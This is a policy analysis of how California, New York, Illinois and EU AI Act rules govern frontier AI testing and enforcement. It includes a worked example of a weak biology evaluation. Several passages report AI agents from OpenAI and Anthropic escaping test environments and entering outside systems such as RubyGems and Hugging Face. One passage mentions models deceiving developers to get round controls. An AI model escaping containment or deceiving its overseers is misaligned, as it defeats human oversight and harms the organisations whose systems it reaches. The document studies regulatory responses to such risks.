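Illinois will require AI companies to be audited every year. The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That should catch a company that skips a promised test, but not a company whose standards never included the test.

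### One weak biology test under two sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer that also sells its model in Europe promises in its framework to use "suitable benchmarks" for biological risk before each release. The testers leave the model's safeguards on and ask it 200 multiple-choice questions. It refuses 60 and gets 110 of the other 140 right. The company counts refusals as wrong answers, so the model's score is 55%, below the company's danger threshold of 70%, even though it scored 79% on the questions it answered.

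In California, the company publishes a summary of the test and the 55% score, and says that no outsiders took part. It has kept the promise in its framework, so it has probably not broken the law. The Attorney General could sue if the framework had promised an uplift trial that never happened, or if the company had falsely said that biologists had checked the result. Readers might spot the problem with the refusals, but only if the summary mentions them.

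An employee might also report a weak test. SB 53 protects staff who assess these risks when they report concerns, if they have good reason to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company, and must share the reports with their directors every quarter. The law helps with the problem the British banker described, that staff had no incentive to show management bad news. But it doesn't reward staff for speaking up, and somebody first has to notice that the test was weak.

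Under the EU's rules, the AI Office could ask for the full records, see how the refusals had lowered the score and conclude that the tests had not adequately drawn out the model's abilities. It can also commission its own evaluation, with access to the model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the company had signed the Code, an outside tester might have found the mistake before release.

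The EU's rules would be less likely to catch the omission if the company had run its quiz competently but held no uplift trial. The company could argue that the state of the art did not require a trial, because none of its rivals had reported one for their flagship models either. A minimum defined by the industry's best practice rises only when one company does more than the others, so each company has a reason not to go first.

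The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier liability example, a company worth $1.5 trillion gained about $59 million a year by spending $300 million on testing instead of the $500 million that was best for society. A yearly fine of $1 million would not change its decision, though the total could be higher if a court found several violations. If the company's turnover were $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and even a 4% yearly chance of paying it would outweigh the gain.

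### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. In California, reports of serious incidents and of risks from internal use are confidential, and the state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The summary may leave out near misses, because SB 53 requires a report for most kinds of incident only if somebody died or was injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers but physically hurts nobody.

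Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

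On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to press reports cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office's requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

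On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company had been fined over the incidents by then.

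The Commission has acknowledged one apparent breach. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required. A regulator can show fairly easily that a report is missing, but will find it much harder to prove that a biology test was too weak, so it may be tempted to concentrate on paperwork.

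### Whether the AI Act covers tests inside a company

The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", centred on when a company places something on the market. He thinks it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still being tested.

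The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes sense for a model the company plans to sell, because the company can hardly assess the model's risks without testing it, and the test can itself be one of the risks. The Commission's argument is weaker for a model the company never intends to sell, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

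The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached the internet. But the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so a court might not accept that it covers a test in which the agent reached the internet by accident.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers are not designed for this problem. It cannot usefully recall a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut a model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify the safeguards they might require, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes the problem.

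California's law is clearer about internal use, but weaker. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But the developer decides how thorough the assessments are.

If developers expect a fine whenever a test with the safeguards turned off goes wrong, they may choose easier tests. The Commission could avoid this by penalising poor containment but not difficult tests, although companies' lawyers may not trust it to maintain the distinction.

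### Costs, paperwork and influence

Compulsory testing burdens small companies most, because a good biology test costs about the same for any company. A $10 million programme would cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million 2% of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion only 0.02%. Supporters of the state laws can reply that most of the duties apply only to large developers. In California, a smaller frontier developer mainly has to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements and publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date.

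The drawback of the exemption is that a small company could also build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The objection about cost is stronger against the AI Act, which has no revenue threshold for the duty to evaluate.

Organisations can also treat testing as paperwork. Some banks ran stress tests mainly to satisfy their regulator, and an AI company could write an impressive framework for the same reason. The state laws are especially vulnerable to this because compliance depends largely on a company's own documents. Brookings argues in their favour that they replace voluntary commitments with legal duties and penalties. A company that has promised a test can no longer quietly skip it as a launch date approaches.

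Publication may also help. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires companies to report to the public, while the AI Act requires them to disclose to regulators. A researcher who reads about a weak test in a public report can criticise it even if the state cannot punish the company for it. But a regulator can see virology questions and security details that would be dangerous to publish.

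Large firms have influenced the rules they have to follow. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but it was removed after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about who could carry out audits, what the audits should include and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station.

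Some of the companies' influence is reasonable, because an auditor will see information that rivals and thieves want, and the companies know more than legislators about how the tests work. The laws were also not solely the companies' idea. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* notes that SB 53's supporters included a large trade union and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body.

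Supporters also say that writing the leading companies' practices into law makes their competitors catch up. This is a good argument for the EU's duty to evaluate but a much weaker one for the state laws, because a competitor can comply with those by publishing a less demanding framework.

### Who would judge the results

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. American supervisors used more than four times as many people for the 2009 bank stress tests. The AI Office has to judge tests in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation on models that developers replace every few months.

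The office can share this work with outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the office, and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. The office can also hire outside evaluators, though it will often compete for them with the companies it regulates. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise.

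New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their offices need not depend entirely on taxpayers. Money alone may not attract people who can tell a serious biology test from a poor one. Compulsory insurance would move some of the work of judging tests to insurers, who would need people with the same expertise.

### Have companies tested more because of the laws?

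The best-documented change so far is in labelling. Anthropic announced that text from future Claude models would carry a hidden watermark to comply with the AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The watermark will help people recognise AI-written text, but it does not involve any more testing for catastrophic risk.

Published tests show no clear effect from SB 53. The share of companies reporting substantive testing barely changed between the Future of Life Institute's indexes of July 2025 and July 2026, though the law took effect in between. Meta, the company that joined those reporting substantive testing, must publish summaries of its assessments under the law, which may have encouraged it to test more or to reveal tests it would have run anyway. But Meta had published a safety framework in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it may already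 have been moving toward more testing or disclosure.

Mistral signed the Code but had published no dangerous-capability evaluation of its flagship model by June 2026. It may have sent regulators results that the public cannot see, or it may have done very little testing, so published tests may not show the EU's influence.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a compulsory safety review before internal use. SB 53 had required large developers since January to describe how they handle decisions about internal use, and the Commission had been asking questions since August. But OpenAI's own agents had caused two serious incidents in the meantime, and these probably influenced the company more than either law.

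Researchers will find it hard to separate these causes. The Texas bond rule took effect for oil and gas producers in different months, which gave Boomhower a comparison group, but SB 53 applied to every large developer on the same day. Companies just below the revenue threshold could serve as a comparison group, but only five to eight companies are above it, so one change of leadership or one accident could easily hide the law's effect.
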